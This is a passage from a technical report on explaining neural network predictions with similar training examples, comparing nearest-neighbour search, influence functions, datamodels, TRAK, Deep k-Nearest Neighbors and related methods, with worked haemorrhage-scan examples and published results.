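where ĉ is the class that the network predicts for x. The contributions add up to the logit of that class, apart from the bias. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, explain that this favours training examples with the same predicted class and with similar features behind the prediction.

In the cat and dog example, the query's contributions are (6, 0, 0). Those of A, B and C are (5.6, 0, 0), (6, 0, 0) and (12, 0, 0). The network predicts dog for D, so D's contributions come from the dog weights and are (0, 6, 0). The distances from the query are now 0.4 for A, 0 for B, 6 for C and 8.5 for D. D falls from second place to last, and B comes first because the third feature no longer affects the distance. Contributions also solve the problem of arbitrary scale, since multiplying a feature by ten and dividing its weights by ten leaves the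 product unchanged.

For networks trained on tabular data, Kenny and Keane found that an unweighted search matched the network's prediction in an average of 91.1% of test cases. Weighting each input by the network's overall sensitivity to it, as in the earlier Korean work, raised this to 94.4%, and the best contribution method reached 99.0%. In five tests on images, using contributions raised average agreement from 0.849 to 0.996. Most of the image networks had further layers between the features and the output, so Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with DeepLIFT, a method that traces a class score back through the layers.

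The improvement for images probably overstates the gain for someone using the last hidden layer, because most of the tests compared activations from an earlier layer. Kenny and Keane also removed the training cases that the network misclassified, so every remaining label matched the network's prediction. They report that agreement was lower with those cases left in, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. More importantly, the predicted class determines which weights each example uses, so part of the agreement comes from the formula, as with gradient cosine, and is not independent evidence that the search reproduces the network's reasoning.

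*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) reports a smaller gain. It estimates contributions in a way that corrects for overlap between features. The test retrieved eight neighbours for each of 10,000 queries from a store of 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. On average, 71.3% of the neighbours matched the query's class, compared with 65.4% when retrieval used the activations of the last hidden layer.

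They also found a case where the weighting hid a mistake. The network classified a picket fence as a space heater with a confidence of 0.90. The contribution search returned four space heaters, whose grids resembled the slats of the fence, while the neighbours by plain activations included two picket fences. The heaters are the more faithful explanation in that they help to show what the network responded to. However, a reader who saw only the heaters would have reason to believe the wrong answer, and would miss the fences, which were a reason to check it.

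### A reasonable default

For most classifiers, a sensible starting point is the Euclidean distance between last-hidden-layer activations, taken exactly as the output layer receives them. Label agreement is close to its highest at this layer, and a small distance there limits how far the logits can differ. Cosine similarity is a good alternative when the length of the feature vectors mainly reflects something irrelevant, such as image contrast, but the dot product is best avoided.

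This default finds neighbours that share the predicted label somewhat less often than gradient cosine or contributions do. That is acceptable because a neighbour with a different label can warn the reader that something is wrong, and a measure that favours matching labels removes much of that warning. Contributions work better in a second search, whose result can appear beside the plain-distance neighbour to show what supports the predicted class.

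Developers should check the default on their own data, for instance by measuring label agreement on about 1,000 held-out examples. They should also look at the neighbours themselves. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends examining the neighbours of validation examples that a nearest-neighbour classifier gets wrong, since these often suggest a better feature space or distance. If the neighbours share little with the query beyond its class, a second example from an earlier layer may be more informative, but the caption should name the layer.

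The layer and distance measure should be fixed before anyone uses the system to explain real predictions. Someone who can try several combinations on each query will often find a convincing neighbour, whether or not the prediction is well founded.

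## Testing whether the retrieved example accounts for the prediction

Distance alone doesn't show whether the nearest neighbour helped to produce the prediction, because that depends on the example's effect during training. Suppose that the fifty nearly identical scans from the earlier case share one feature vector, that 45 are labelled "haemorrhage" and 5 "no haemorrhage", and that no other scan affects the network's output for that vector. The network fits these labels best by giving every such scan a haemorrhage probability of 45/50, or 0.90. A query with the same feature vector gets the same probability, and any of the 45 could be retrieved as its nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Without that one scan, the best fit would be 44/49, which still rounds to 0.90. Without all 45, it would be zero, so the prediction is explained by the group rather than by the retrieved scan.

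### Removing the neighbours and retraining

The direct test is to remove the retrieved examples, retrain the network on the rest, and see whether the prediction changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this for 500 test images from MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10. For each image, they trained five networks from scratch, leaving out its nearest 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 neighbours, for a total of 5,000 networks. The table shows the share of test images whose predicted label changed.

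| Neighbours removed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, removing one of the 50,000 training images seems to change a fifth of the predictions. Removing twenty has no greater effect, so it is hard to believe that one image matters so much. With 500 test images, a rate near 22% varies by about two percentage points by chance, so the test could have missed a slight upward trend as more images were removed, but not a strong one.

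A more likely cause is the retraining itself. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so two networks trained on identical data will classify some inputs differently. Two networks that each classify 88% of images correctly could differ on as many as 24%, although in practice the figure is lower because their errors overlap. The experiment needed a control to separate the two causes, such as retraining on the full training set or retraining after removing the same number of random images. Yadav and Chaudhuri report neither, so their figures don't show how many flips the missing neighbours caused.

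Their loss measurements also point to retraining as the cause. Loss is lower when the network's output fits the correct label better, so if the neighbours had supported correct answers, removing them should have raised it. On CIFAR-10, it fell for roughly 70% of the test images, however many neighbours were removed. One unlucky original training run would produce this pattern, because every retrained network would tend to have a lower loss than the original. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining examples hold enough information to make up for the missing ones. That fits the MNIST results well, but it can't explain why so many predicted labels changed on CIFAR-10.

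Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) handled this problem much more carefully in *Datamodels*. For most of the removals they tested, they trained 20 networks and compared their average result with that of 10,000 networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. Averaging over 20 networks instead of one greatly reduced the unexplained variation. They also measured the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, which can reveal a weakening of the prediction too small to change the label.

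Training noise can obscure the effect of removing even very large groups of training examples. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) sorted 28,000 photographs of faces into 12 clusters and retrained an image generator without each cluster in turn. Networks trained with different random seeds agreed only 25% of the time on which cluster's removal changed a given generated image most, compared with 8% by chance.

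### Influence functions

Retraining many networks for every query usually takes too much computation, so researchers often estimate the result of retraining instead. The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. *Interpreting the decisions of CNNs via influence functions* (Aamir, Tamosiunaite and Wörgötter, 2023) sets out the derivation for an image classifier.

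Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Suppose one example z receives a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. The best weights then shift at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The weights move further in directions where the loss is flat than where it is steep. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the query x gives the influence of z on x:

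I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that the query's loss will change by −I(z, x)/n. If this change is positive, the loss would rise without z, so z was helping.

The Hessian H of a network with p weights has p² entries. MobileNetV2 has 2.2 million weights, so its Hessian has nearly five trillion entries, and programs approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient without writing out H. Aamir and colleagues did this separately for each of the 16 layers of VGG16, an image classifier, using 30,000 training images and 200 test images. For the unaltered test images, the training image with the highest total score belonged to the class that the network predicted.

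The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and that the effect of slightly changing an example's weight approximates the effect of removing the example entirely. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, call the first assumption unrealistic in practice. The estimates are therefore a reliable standard for judging nearest neighbours only if retraining confirms them, which often takes too much compute for large language models.

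Yadav and Chaudhuri compared nearest neighbours with influence functions and found little difference. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores flipped between 19% and 23% of the CIFAR-10 labels and none on MNIST. However, to save computation, they used 100 test images instead of 500 and searched for influential examples in a sample of only 1,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, each truly influential image had a 2% chance of being in that sample. They also froze every layer except the last, so retraining could not change the features.

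The nearest neighbours were therefore compared with the best of a small random sample, and Yadav and Chaudhuri themselves suspected that the sampling explained the similar results. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the predictions flipped, which is suspiciously high for removing at most 20 images, few of them likely to be the most influential, and adjusting only the last layer. This is another sign that many of the flips had little to do with the removed images.

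### What similarity leaves out

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relates similarity to influence by showing that the dot product of two feature vectors is exactly the effect of one artificial training step. The step has size η, changes only the output layer, and raises the score of training example t whatever its label. The output weights w become w + ηh(t), where h(t) is the feature vector of t, so the score of the query x changes by η h(x) · h(t).

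An actual training step also depends on the example's label and on how well the network already fits it. For a classifier with a single logit, let y be 1 if t is labelled "haemorrhage" and 0 if not, and let p(t) be the probability of haemorrhage that the network gives it. Leaving out the bias, one step on t changes the query's logit by

η × (y − p(t)) × h(x) · h(t).

In the haemorrhage example from the start of the report, the query had the feature vector (2, 0, 1) and scan A had (2, 1, 1). Suppose the training set also contains scans C and D, whose feature vectors are identical to the query's but whose labels differ.

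| Scan | Label | Distance to query | y − p(t) | Change in the query's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | haemorrhage | 1 | 0.38 | +1.9η |
| C | haemorrhage | 0 | 0.18 | +0.9η |
| D | no haemorrhage | 0 | −0.82 | −4.1η |

A supports the prediction about twice as strongly as C, even though C is closer, because the network already fits C better and so changes less when trained on it. D is as close as C but moves the network away from its prediction. One training step is much simpler than a full training run, but it shows how a ranking by distance can differ from a ranking by effect.

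Li and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with wrong labels. They trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them mislabelled, and ranked the images by their estimated harm to predictions on a trusted set. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, similarity at the last hidden layer scored 0.216 and a random order 0.198. In a separate comparison, including the training examples' errors in the similarity measure raised its score from 0.218 to 0.337. The best version of TracIn, which compares the gradients of two examples at several points during training, reached 0.602. Similarity scored poorly because it ignores labels, and a mislabelled image can look like a correctly labelled one.

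Whether an example influenced a prediction also depends on what would change in training and which output is measured, so anyone asking the question has to specify both. Using a simple classifier for which they could calculate effects accurately, Li and colleagues ranked training examples by their effect on the query's loss and by their effect on its logit. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.41. Effects after one training step had almost no correlation (0.04) with estimated effects after training to a new minimum.

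### Datamodels and TRAK

Instead of deriving the effects from a formula, Ilyas and colleagues estimated them from an enormous number of training runs. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they then fitted a linear function, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the training images used:

predicted margin = θ₀ + Σ θᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the chosen half and 0 if it was not. The weight θᵢ estimates how much image i raises or lowers the margin. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of images and retrained, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.96, so the weights are a good guide to what removal would do.

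They used the weights to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image on average. For about half of the 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The search may have missed smaller sets. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of cases. Most of these predictions therefore seem to depend on dozens or hundreds of examples, so a single retrieved neighbour could account for only a small part of each.

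Ilyas and colleagues repeated the search with other ways of choosing images, including Euclidean distance at the last hidden layer. Even with the best of these, they had to remove more than 600 images to overturn a fifth of the predictions. Among these alternatives, TracIn had the largest effects and distance came second, ahead of influence functions calculated for the last layer alone. Removing the nearest neighbours thus has some effect on the prediction, but removing other sets of images can have a much larger one.

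A better distance measure probably wouldn't close the gap. Averaging the distance rankings from 1,000 networks didn't noticeably improve the results. Cosine similarity performed much like Euclidean distance, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) also reports, while the dot product again did worse.

The training images that most influence a prediction, those with the largest positive or negative datamodel weights, usually look like the test image. Those with positive weights tend to belong to its class, and those with negative weights to other classes. A similar image from another class may therefore have made the correct prediction less likely, and this can't be determined from its distance to the test image.

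A training example can influence a prediction even if it is a poor match for the query. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a prediction that would change if one training example were removed, although that example seemed only superficially similar to the query. Such a case may be a reason to overrule the prediction, but a nearest-neighbour search could easily miss it.

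Because datamodels take so many training runs, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, developed a cheaper approximation. TRAK treats the trained network as if its output were a linear function of its weights. It computes a gradient for each example, compresses it by random projection, and applies a known formula for removing one example from a simple linear classifier. If g(x) is the compressed gradient for the query, g(zᵢ) is the one for training example i, and G is the matrix of all the training gradients, the score is essentially

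g(x)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example i. The full method averages over several networks. The inverse matrix reduces the score of an example when many others have similar gradients, as with the 50 identical scans. The last factor reduces the score when the network already fits the example well, as with scan C. A nearest-neighbour search makes neither correction.

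To compare methods, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the training data. For each method, they added up the scores it gave the examples in each half and checked whether the totals ranked the halves in the same order as the networks' outputs. They concluded that similarity between representations could not meaningfully predict this order. TRAK reached a rank correlation of about 0.36 on CIFAR-10, much better but still moderate. The test is rather harsh on nearest neighbours, because it adds up scores for 25,000 images at a time, nearly all of which are too distant to appear in an explanation.

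Park and colleagues also applied TRAK to a model that matches photographs with captions. For one query, the nearest training example showed a polar bear and had a negative score, meaning that it had probably made the correct match harder to learn. For another, the nearest examples all showed giraffes, but the examples with the highest TRAK scores had captions containing "a couple of animals", and some showed no giraffe. These are only two queries, and the scores are estimates, but they show that the nearest example can differ from the one that most helped the model learn the match.

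### When the neighbours reveal the cause

To compare several methods, Tailor and colleagues took test inputs that a network had classified correctly, removed the training examples of the same class that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and counted how many predictions became wrong. They also removed random examples as a control, which Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment lacked. On two image datasets and one text dataset, removing the examples ranked highest by cosine similarity at the last hidden layer overturned fewer predictions than removing those chosen by the best new method, which scores a group of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it. Cosine similarity also did worse than TRAK on CIFAR-10.

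Tailor and colleagues got a very different result when they planted the cause of the predictions themselves. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 50 training images in each CIFAR-10 class and relabelled those images as the next class. The network learned this false rule and applied it to almost every test image that carried the pattern. The correct explanation for each of these test images was a known group of 50 training images. The 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity included 98.5% of that group on average, compared with 0.9% for TRAK, which is no better than a random choice, and 5.8% for KronInfluence, an implementation of influence functions.

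Similarity probably did so well because the network had learned to represent all images with the pattern in much the same way. The test suits similarity unusually well, since one conspicuous feature determined the answer and TRAK used one trained network instead of several. The test also measures whether a method can find the responsible group of images, which is easier than showing that any single image mattered. If someone removed only the nearest neighbour, the network would still learn the same rule from the other 49 images.

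Briq and colleagues also found similarity useful for identifying influential groups of training examples. They averaged the effects of removing each of 12 clusters over five training runs, then compared each generated image with the clusters' centres. In 52% of cases, the most similar cluster was the one whose removal changed the image most. A gradient-based method identified that cluster in 33% of cases. They measured similarity with DINOv2, a separately trained image model, so the result supports using similarity in general more than it supports using similarity in a network's own last hidden layer.

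A developer who suspects that a shared feature caused a prediction can use the neighbours to decide what to remove from the training set. If the retrieved scans all carry the same hospital's stamp, for example, the developer can remove every scan with that stamp and retrain several times. As a control, the developer can do the same after removing an equal number of random scans with the same mix of labels.

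### Dodge's objection

Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that explaining a prediction by past cases is sound only when the model is a k-nearest-neighbours classifier or something similar. An explanation is sound in this sense if it contains nothing untrue about the model. Neighbours do decide the output of such a classifier, but an ordinary network doesn't look up past cases when it makes a prediction. Presenting a case as the reason therefore describes a procedure that the network doesn't follow, which Dodge called "lying to people" in a talk that led to the paper.

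Dodge also argues that a similar case describes a decision without justifying it. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly replied that that was where the money was. The answer is true but does not explain why he wanted the money or why robbery was a good idea. Similarly, a retrieved scan provides context for a diagnosis but does not show how the network reached it.

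Dodge also objects that readers can learn almost nothing about the decision boundary from similar cases. Two cases the same distance apart can get the same prediction far from the boundary but different predictions close to it. This is a fair criticism of a display that gives only the distance to the neighbour, but developers can also show the distance to the boundary.

In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues explained predictions about reoffending by citing people with identical recorded characteristics. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted outcome. This evidence applies less directly to feature vectors because the study compared inputs, but the labels of cases retrieved at the last hidden layer can also contradict the prediction.

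The most direct reply to the charge that these explanations are unsound is to claim less for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires only that the model represent the retrieved training data similarly to its output, and explicitly makes no claim about training influence. The similarity must come from the model's own representation, which is guaranteed if the part of the model that produces the search vectors also feeds the prediction, as it does when the vectors come from the last hidden layer.

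This reply succeeds if the caption claims no more than the reply does. The caption can say "The network represents this training scan most like the new one", which is true whether or not the network uses past cases to make predictions. If it says "The network reported bleeding because of this scan", it makes a causal claim that would need evidence from removing the scan and retraining the network.

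The modest statement is still useful, because scans with almost identical feature vectors get almost identical logits even if neither scan affected what the network learned. A doctor who sees that the two scans have nothing medically relevant in common has reason to doubt the prediction. In the experiment with planted patterns, someone looking at the neighbours could notice the same mark in the corner of every image and suspect a fault, without knowing whether any of those images affected the prediction.

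## Comparing the prediction with the neighbours' labels

Each retrieved example has a label, so a reader can check whether annotators put similar training examples in the predicted class. The simplest summary is the share of the k-nearest neighbours whose label matches the prediction. Caicedo and colleagues call this kind of share class purity. With C classes, a value near 1 means that nearly all the neighbours have the predicted label, while a value near 1/C is little better than randomly mixed labels would give.

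If every neighbour has the predicted label, the prediction is consistent with the training data. It may still be wrong, because the output layer and the search use the same feature vector. If the network has mistaken a calcium deposit for blood, the scan's feature vector probably resembles those of scans that do show blood, so the neighbours' labels will seem to confirm the mistake. This is one likely reason about half the errors in the NASA test came from unanimous votes.

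Agreement between the prediction and the neighbours' labels doesn't show that the network relies on those neighbours. *DNN or k-NN* (2018) measured how often a network and a vote among 30 neighbours chose the same class, and presented the results as early evidence that a network which generalises well classifies new data by its nearest training examples. But the network and the vote use the same feature vector, which could produce this agreement without any such reliance.

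Disagreement between the prediction and the neighbours' labels is less common than agreement and usually more informative. The input may lie near the border between two classes, a neighbour may have the wrong label, someone may have manipulated the input, or the prediction may be wrong. The network's prediction for each neighbour, stored when the index was built, helps distinguish these causes.

Suppose the network predicts "haemorrhage" for a new scan whose nearest neighbour is labelled "no haemorrhage". If the network's prediction for the neighbour matches that label, the decision boundary runs between the two scans. Mixed labels among the other neighbours and a small gap between the top two logits would then suggest a borderline case. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, argue that a system should not confidently assign such an input to any single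 class. They suggest withholding the prediction or, if such cases matter, collecting and labelling more of them.

If the network also predicts "haemorrhage" for the neighbour, someone has to examine the neighbour to find out whether its label is wrong or the network has made the same mistake on both scans.

When several correctly labelled neighbours share a class other than the predicted one, the prediction is worth checking, but the neighbours' class may also be wrong. *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors* (Schneider, 2023) replaced a network's output for each test image with the average of its outputs for the three nearest training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this raised one network's accuracy from 57.7% to 58.6% and lowered another's from 50.5% to 44.8%. So when the two methods predicted different classes, the neighbours' average was right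 more often than the first network's own output, but less often than the second's. Developers can use held-out data to measure which is right more often for their own network.

According to *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), neighbour agreement is unreliable when classes overlap or differ greatly in size, and it depends on the choice of k. For example, if a rare kind of bleed has only four training scans and the search returns nine neighbours, at least five must have another label, however clear the new case is.

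### Finding wrong labels

The same comparison can reveal annotation errors in the training set. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a rule that flags an example when most of its neighbours have a different label, and traces the rule to work by Wilson in 1972. Some of the flagged examples will be unusual but correctly labelled. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) therefore adds a second check. It trains a model on the examples that passed the first check, then clears a flagged example if this model predicts its recorded label.

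The rule works poorly once the network has learned the wrong labels. During training, the network adjusts its features until they fit the labels, including the incorrect ones. A cat mislabelled as a dog can end up among the dogs, where its neighbours' labels all match its wrong label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by finding the nearest class to each mislabelled image, excluding the labelled class. This was the true class in only 0 to 8% of cases, whereas a random guess among the nine other classes would be right 11% of the time.

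The network's stored prediction doesn't help here either, because it will match the wrong label. A developer can avoid this by splitting the training set into parts, training a network without each part in turn, and checking each example with the network that wasn't trained on it.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

None of this shows how much disagreement is normal for a given network. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, addressed this by comparing each query's disagreement with that of labelled examples held out from training. Their method, DkNN, also looks for neighbours at every layer instead of only the last hidden layer, and it doesn't change the network's weights.

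1. Pass the training set through the network and store the activations of every layer.
2. Take a set of labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. For each one, find the k nearest training examples at every layer, and count how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a label different from the calibration example's own.
3. Find the neighbours of the query x in the same way. For each class j, count the neighbours whose label is not j. This count, α(x, j), is called the nonconformity.
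4. For each class, calculate p_j(x), the share of calibration counts that are at least as large as α(x, j).
5. Predict the class with the largest p_j(x). This largest value is the prediction's credibility. One minus the second-largest value is its confidence.

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration examples. The following example uses much smaller, invented numbers. A haemorrhage classifier has three layers, and the search returns five neighbours at each, or 15 in all. Of 20 calibration scans, nine have no disagreeing neighbours, four have 1, three have 2, two have 3, one has 5 and one has 7. Two new scans, P and Q, give these results:

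| | Scan P | Scan Q |
|---|---|---|
| "Haemorrhage" neighbours, first layer | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| "Haemorrhage" neighbours, second layer | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| "Haemorrhage" neighbours, last hidden layer | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Count against "haemorrhage" | 3 | 7 |
| Count against "no haemorrhage" | 12 | 8 |
| p for "haemorrhage" | 4/20 = 0.20 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| p for "no haemorrhage" | 0 | 0 |

DkNN predicts haemorrhage for both scans. The confidence is 1 for both, because no calibration scan has eight or more disagreeing neighbours, but the credibility is 0.20 for P and 0.05 for Q. Searching only the last hidden layer would not have distinguished the scans, because all five neighbours of each scan have labels that match the prediction.

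Credibility measures how unusual the disagreement between a prediction and its neighbours' labels is, not the probability that the prediction is right. P's credibility may look low for a scan with 80% of its neighbours in agreement, but 16 of the 20 calibration scans had less disagreement than P. If the calibration set is large and comes from the same source as the queries, at most about 5% of ordinary queries should have a credibility of 0.05 or less. An operator can therefore choose a cut-off based on how many ordinary scans the staff have time to review.

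DkNN's predictions were about as accurate as the network's own. Using DkNN instead of the network alone changed accuracy from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and from 93.4% to 93.6% on a set of traffic signs.

Credibility was also low for inputs unlike the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the MNIST network pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's average probability for its chosen digit was 33%. When they gave the SVHN network photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 15% and 52%. These averages probably exaggerate credibility's advantage, because the two scores have different scales. The networks gave most ordinary test images a probability above 0.8, whereas the credibility of ordinary SVHN images was spread across the whole range. A fairer test would measure how well each score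 separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

The score also helped to find errors in the test sets. Papernot and McDaniel looked for images where DkNN gave high credibility to a class other than the recorded one. They found a 4 labelled as a 9 and a 5 labelled as a 1, as well as some digits that a person could read either way. They found no wrong labels among the traffic signs.

### Manipulated inputs

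An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. The alteration's effect is small at the first layer and grows as the image passes through the network. Neighbours from early layers therefore tend to have the correct label, while those from later layers have the label the attacker wants, much like the neighbours of scan Q.

How much the neighbours' labels help depends on the attack. On SVHN images altered by one method, the network classified 4.7% correctly and DkNN 80.5%. On those altered by another, DkNN classified only 17.9% correctly, although most of its wrong answers had low credibility.

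Attackers can also adapt to the defence. Papernot and McDaniel altered images so that their first-layer activations resembled those of an image from another class, which tends to make the neighbours at later layers match that class too. This changed DkNN's prediction for 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images. Many of the altered digits had become ambiguous to people as well, so some of the changed predictions are hard to count as failures. Papernot and Frosst later left open how well such methods can resist attack. A mismatch between layers is a good reason to inspect an input, but an input without one may still have been tampered with.

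Comparing labels is possible only if the search covers every class. Papernot and McDaniel also examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet classifier had labelled "basketball". An earlier study had used the photograph as evidence of bias related to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images from the predicted class alone, so every label necessarily matched the prediction. Seven images showed black players and three showed white players. Many also showed a ball in the air, which suggested that the football had contributed to the mistake. When the researchers cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class were of white tennis players on grass. This change supports their suggestion about the ball, but as they acknowledged, it doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour.

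### Neighbour agreement in text classification

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) used DkNN to find out which words a text classifier depends on. The usual approach is to delete one word at a time and see how far the predicted class's probability falls. They instead measured the fall in conformity, the percentage of neighbours, over all layers, that belong to the predicted class. When they predicted by neighbours, accuracy was at most 0.4 points below the original on five tasks with two kinds of network, and on a sixth task it fell from 81.2% to 81.0%.

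In film reviews averaging about 20 words, conformity highlighted 3.65 words per review, while the usual measure, the fall in probability, highlighted 5.79. Conformity also handled context better. In "terribly charismatic", for example, "terribly" strengthens the praise. Wallace and colleagues put "terribly" into 66 positive examples and ranked every word from most negative to most positive. Its average rank was 7.9 by conformity and 1.68 by the fall in probability, so the usual measure nearly always ranked it among the most negative words.

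This neatness may come partly from insensitivity. If deleting a word weakens the prediction but all the neighbours remain in the predicted class, conformity doesn't change. Wallace and colleagues found that when a review expressed the same opinion in several ways, the method sometimes highlighted nothing.

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) studied two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used the neighbours' vote, with closer neighbours weighted more heavily, only when the model's own probability fell below a threshold chosen on validation data. Across four datasets, accuracy never fell, but most gains were half a percentage point or less. The largest gain was RoBERTa's rise from 44.4% to 47.9% on a dataset that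 people had written to fool earlier models.

Disagreement was more useful for finding wrong labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of 1,666 training examples and trained BERT on the full set. They compared BERT's prediction for each validation example with the label of its nearest neighbour, and flagged the neighbour if the two differed. This found 73% of the wrong labels, and 84% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. They would have had to check about 65% of the training set to find as many by starting with the examples that BERT fitted worst. The method probably works best before a model has fully fitted its wrong labels, given the later results on CIFAR-10.

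The neighbours of misclassified examples also revealed false rules that the model had learned. In one case, BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction, and the nearest examples were contradictions that mentioned colours. A separate method for scoring words confirmed that the colours had affected the prediction. Adding training examples designed to remove such patterns corrected this error but introduced another. BERT now associated the word "not" with contradiction, and its accuracy fell by 10% on sentences that contained a negation but did follow from the first sentence.

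Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved examples mattered in training. When they removed the 10% of examples that the search returned most often and retrained BERT, its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that frequently retrieved examples are valuable as a group. But the test measured overall performance, so it doesn't support their further conclusion that individual predictions depend on their own neighbours.

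### Letting the neighbours make the prediction

If the neighbours determine the answer, they explain it by construction. In Schneider's main method, they partly determine it. The method takes a weighted average of the network's outputs, with a weight of 88% for the query and 4% for each of the three nearest training examples. On ImageNet, about 99% of predictions were the same as those from the network's output for the query alone.

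In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease replaced the output layer with a simpler classifier. They trained a language model as usual, then gave the feature vectors from its last hidden layer to the classifier, which could be a vote among nearest neighbours, a decision tree, or a method that assigns each query to the nearest of a few clusters. Dong and colleagues' vote at a chosen layer works on the same principle. In *Wrapper Boxes*, the neighbour vote's accuracy differed from the original model's by less than one percentage point in all six combinations of three models and two datasets.

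Two classifiers with similar accuracy can make different kinds of error. With one model, DeBERTa, the neighbour vote was slightly more accurate than the original at toxicity detection. It detected fewer of the toxic statements (68.3%, down from 73.9%) but raised fewer false alarms. Anyone who replaces an output layer to get better explanations should check the error rate for each class.

Su and colleagues state that the examples explain the wrapper's decision, not the original network's, which can differ. The explanation is complete only if the reader sees every example that voted. If nine neighbours vote five to four, most of the nearest three may have the losing label. For such cases, Su and colleagues suggest choosing examples whose majority label matches the prediction. This could make a close vote look decisive, so the display should also give the full vote count.

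*Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) builds the comparison with training examples into the network. In its model, NN-kNN, each stored example, or case, has a learned radius and weight. A query activates a case strongly if it falls well inside the case's radius and hardly at all if it falls outside. The model multiplies each activation by the case's weight and adds up the results for each class to get the class scores. Unlike an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, NN-kNN can leave every case almost inactive when none is close to the query.

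NN-kNN was about as accurate as an ordinary network with the same feature layers, but that network classified only 68.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while one of Schneider's small networks reached 85%. To save computation, NN-kNN compared each query with only 500 sampled cases, so the explanation may leave out the most similar training image. The strongest case can belong to a different class from the predicted one if several weaker cases together outweigh it. Ye and colleagues have not yet formally tested whether people find the explanations helpful.

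In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) trained a network to identify a training example directly. The simplest version has one output for every training example and predicts the label of the highest-scoring example. When the target was always the exact image, the network memorised the training set and generalised badly, with an accuracy of 30.3% on CIFAR-10. When a random image from the same class replaced the exact image as the target half the time, accuracy rose to 65.1%, but the network correctly identified only 47.3% of its training images.

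A second version adds a separate output for the class, so the named example no longer determines the prediction. It reached 75.7% or 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the design. The more accurate design chooses the class first and then names an example from that class, so the example's label always matches the prediction and can't reveal a mistake. Size is another obstacle, because with 60,000 training images, the final layer of the simplest version needs about 123 million weights. Kayyam and colleagues found that training on a subset of the images reduces the size, but the network then can't retrieve the others.

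The table compares the accuracy of these methods with that of an ordinary class output. The provenance network had no separate baseline in this test, so the table compares it with the 75.7% version.

| Method | Data | Ordinary output | Example-based prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Wrapper box, neighbour vote | Toxic statements (DeBERTa) | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Wrapper box, neighbour vote | Sentence pairs (DeBERTa) | 91.8% | 91.0% |
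| NN-kNN | CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 68.8% |
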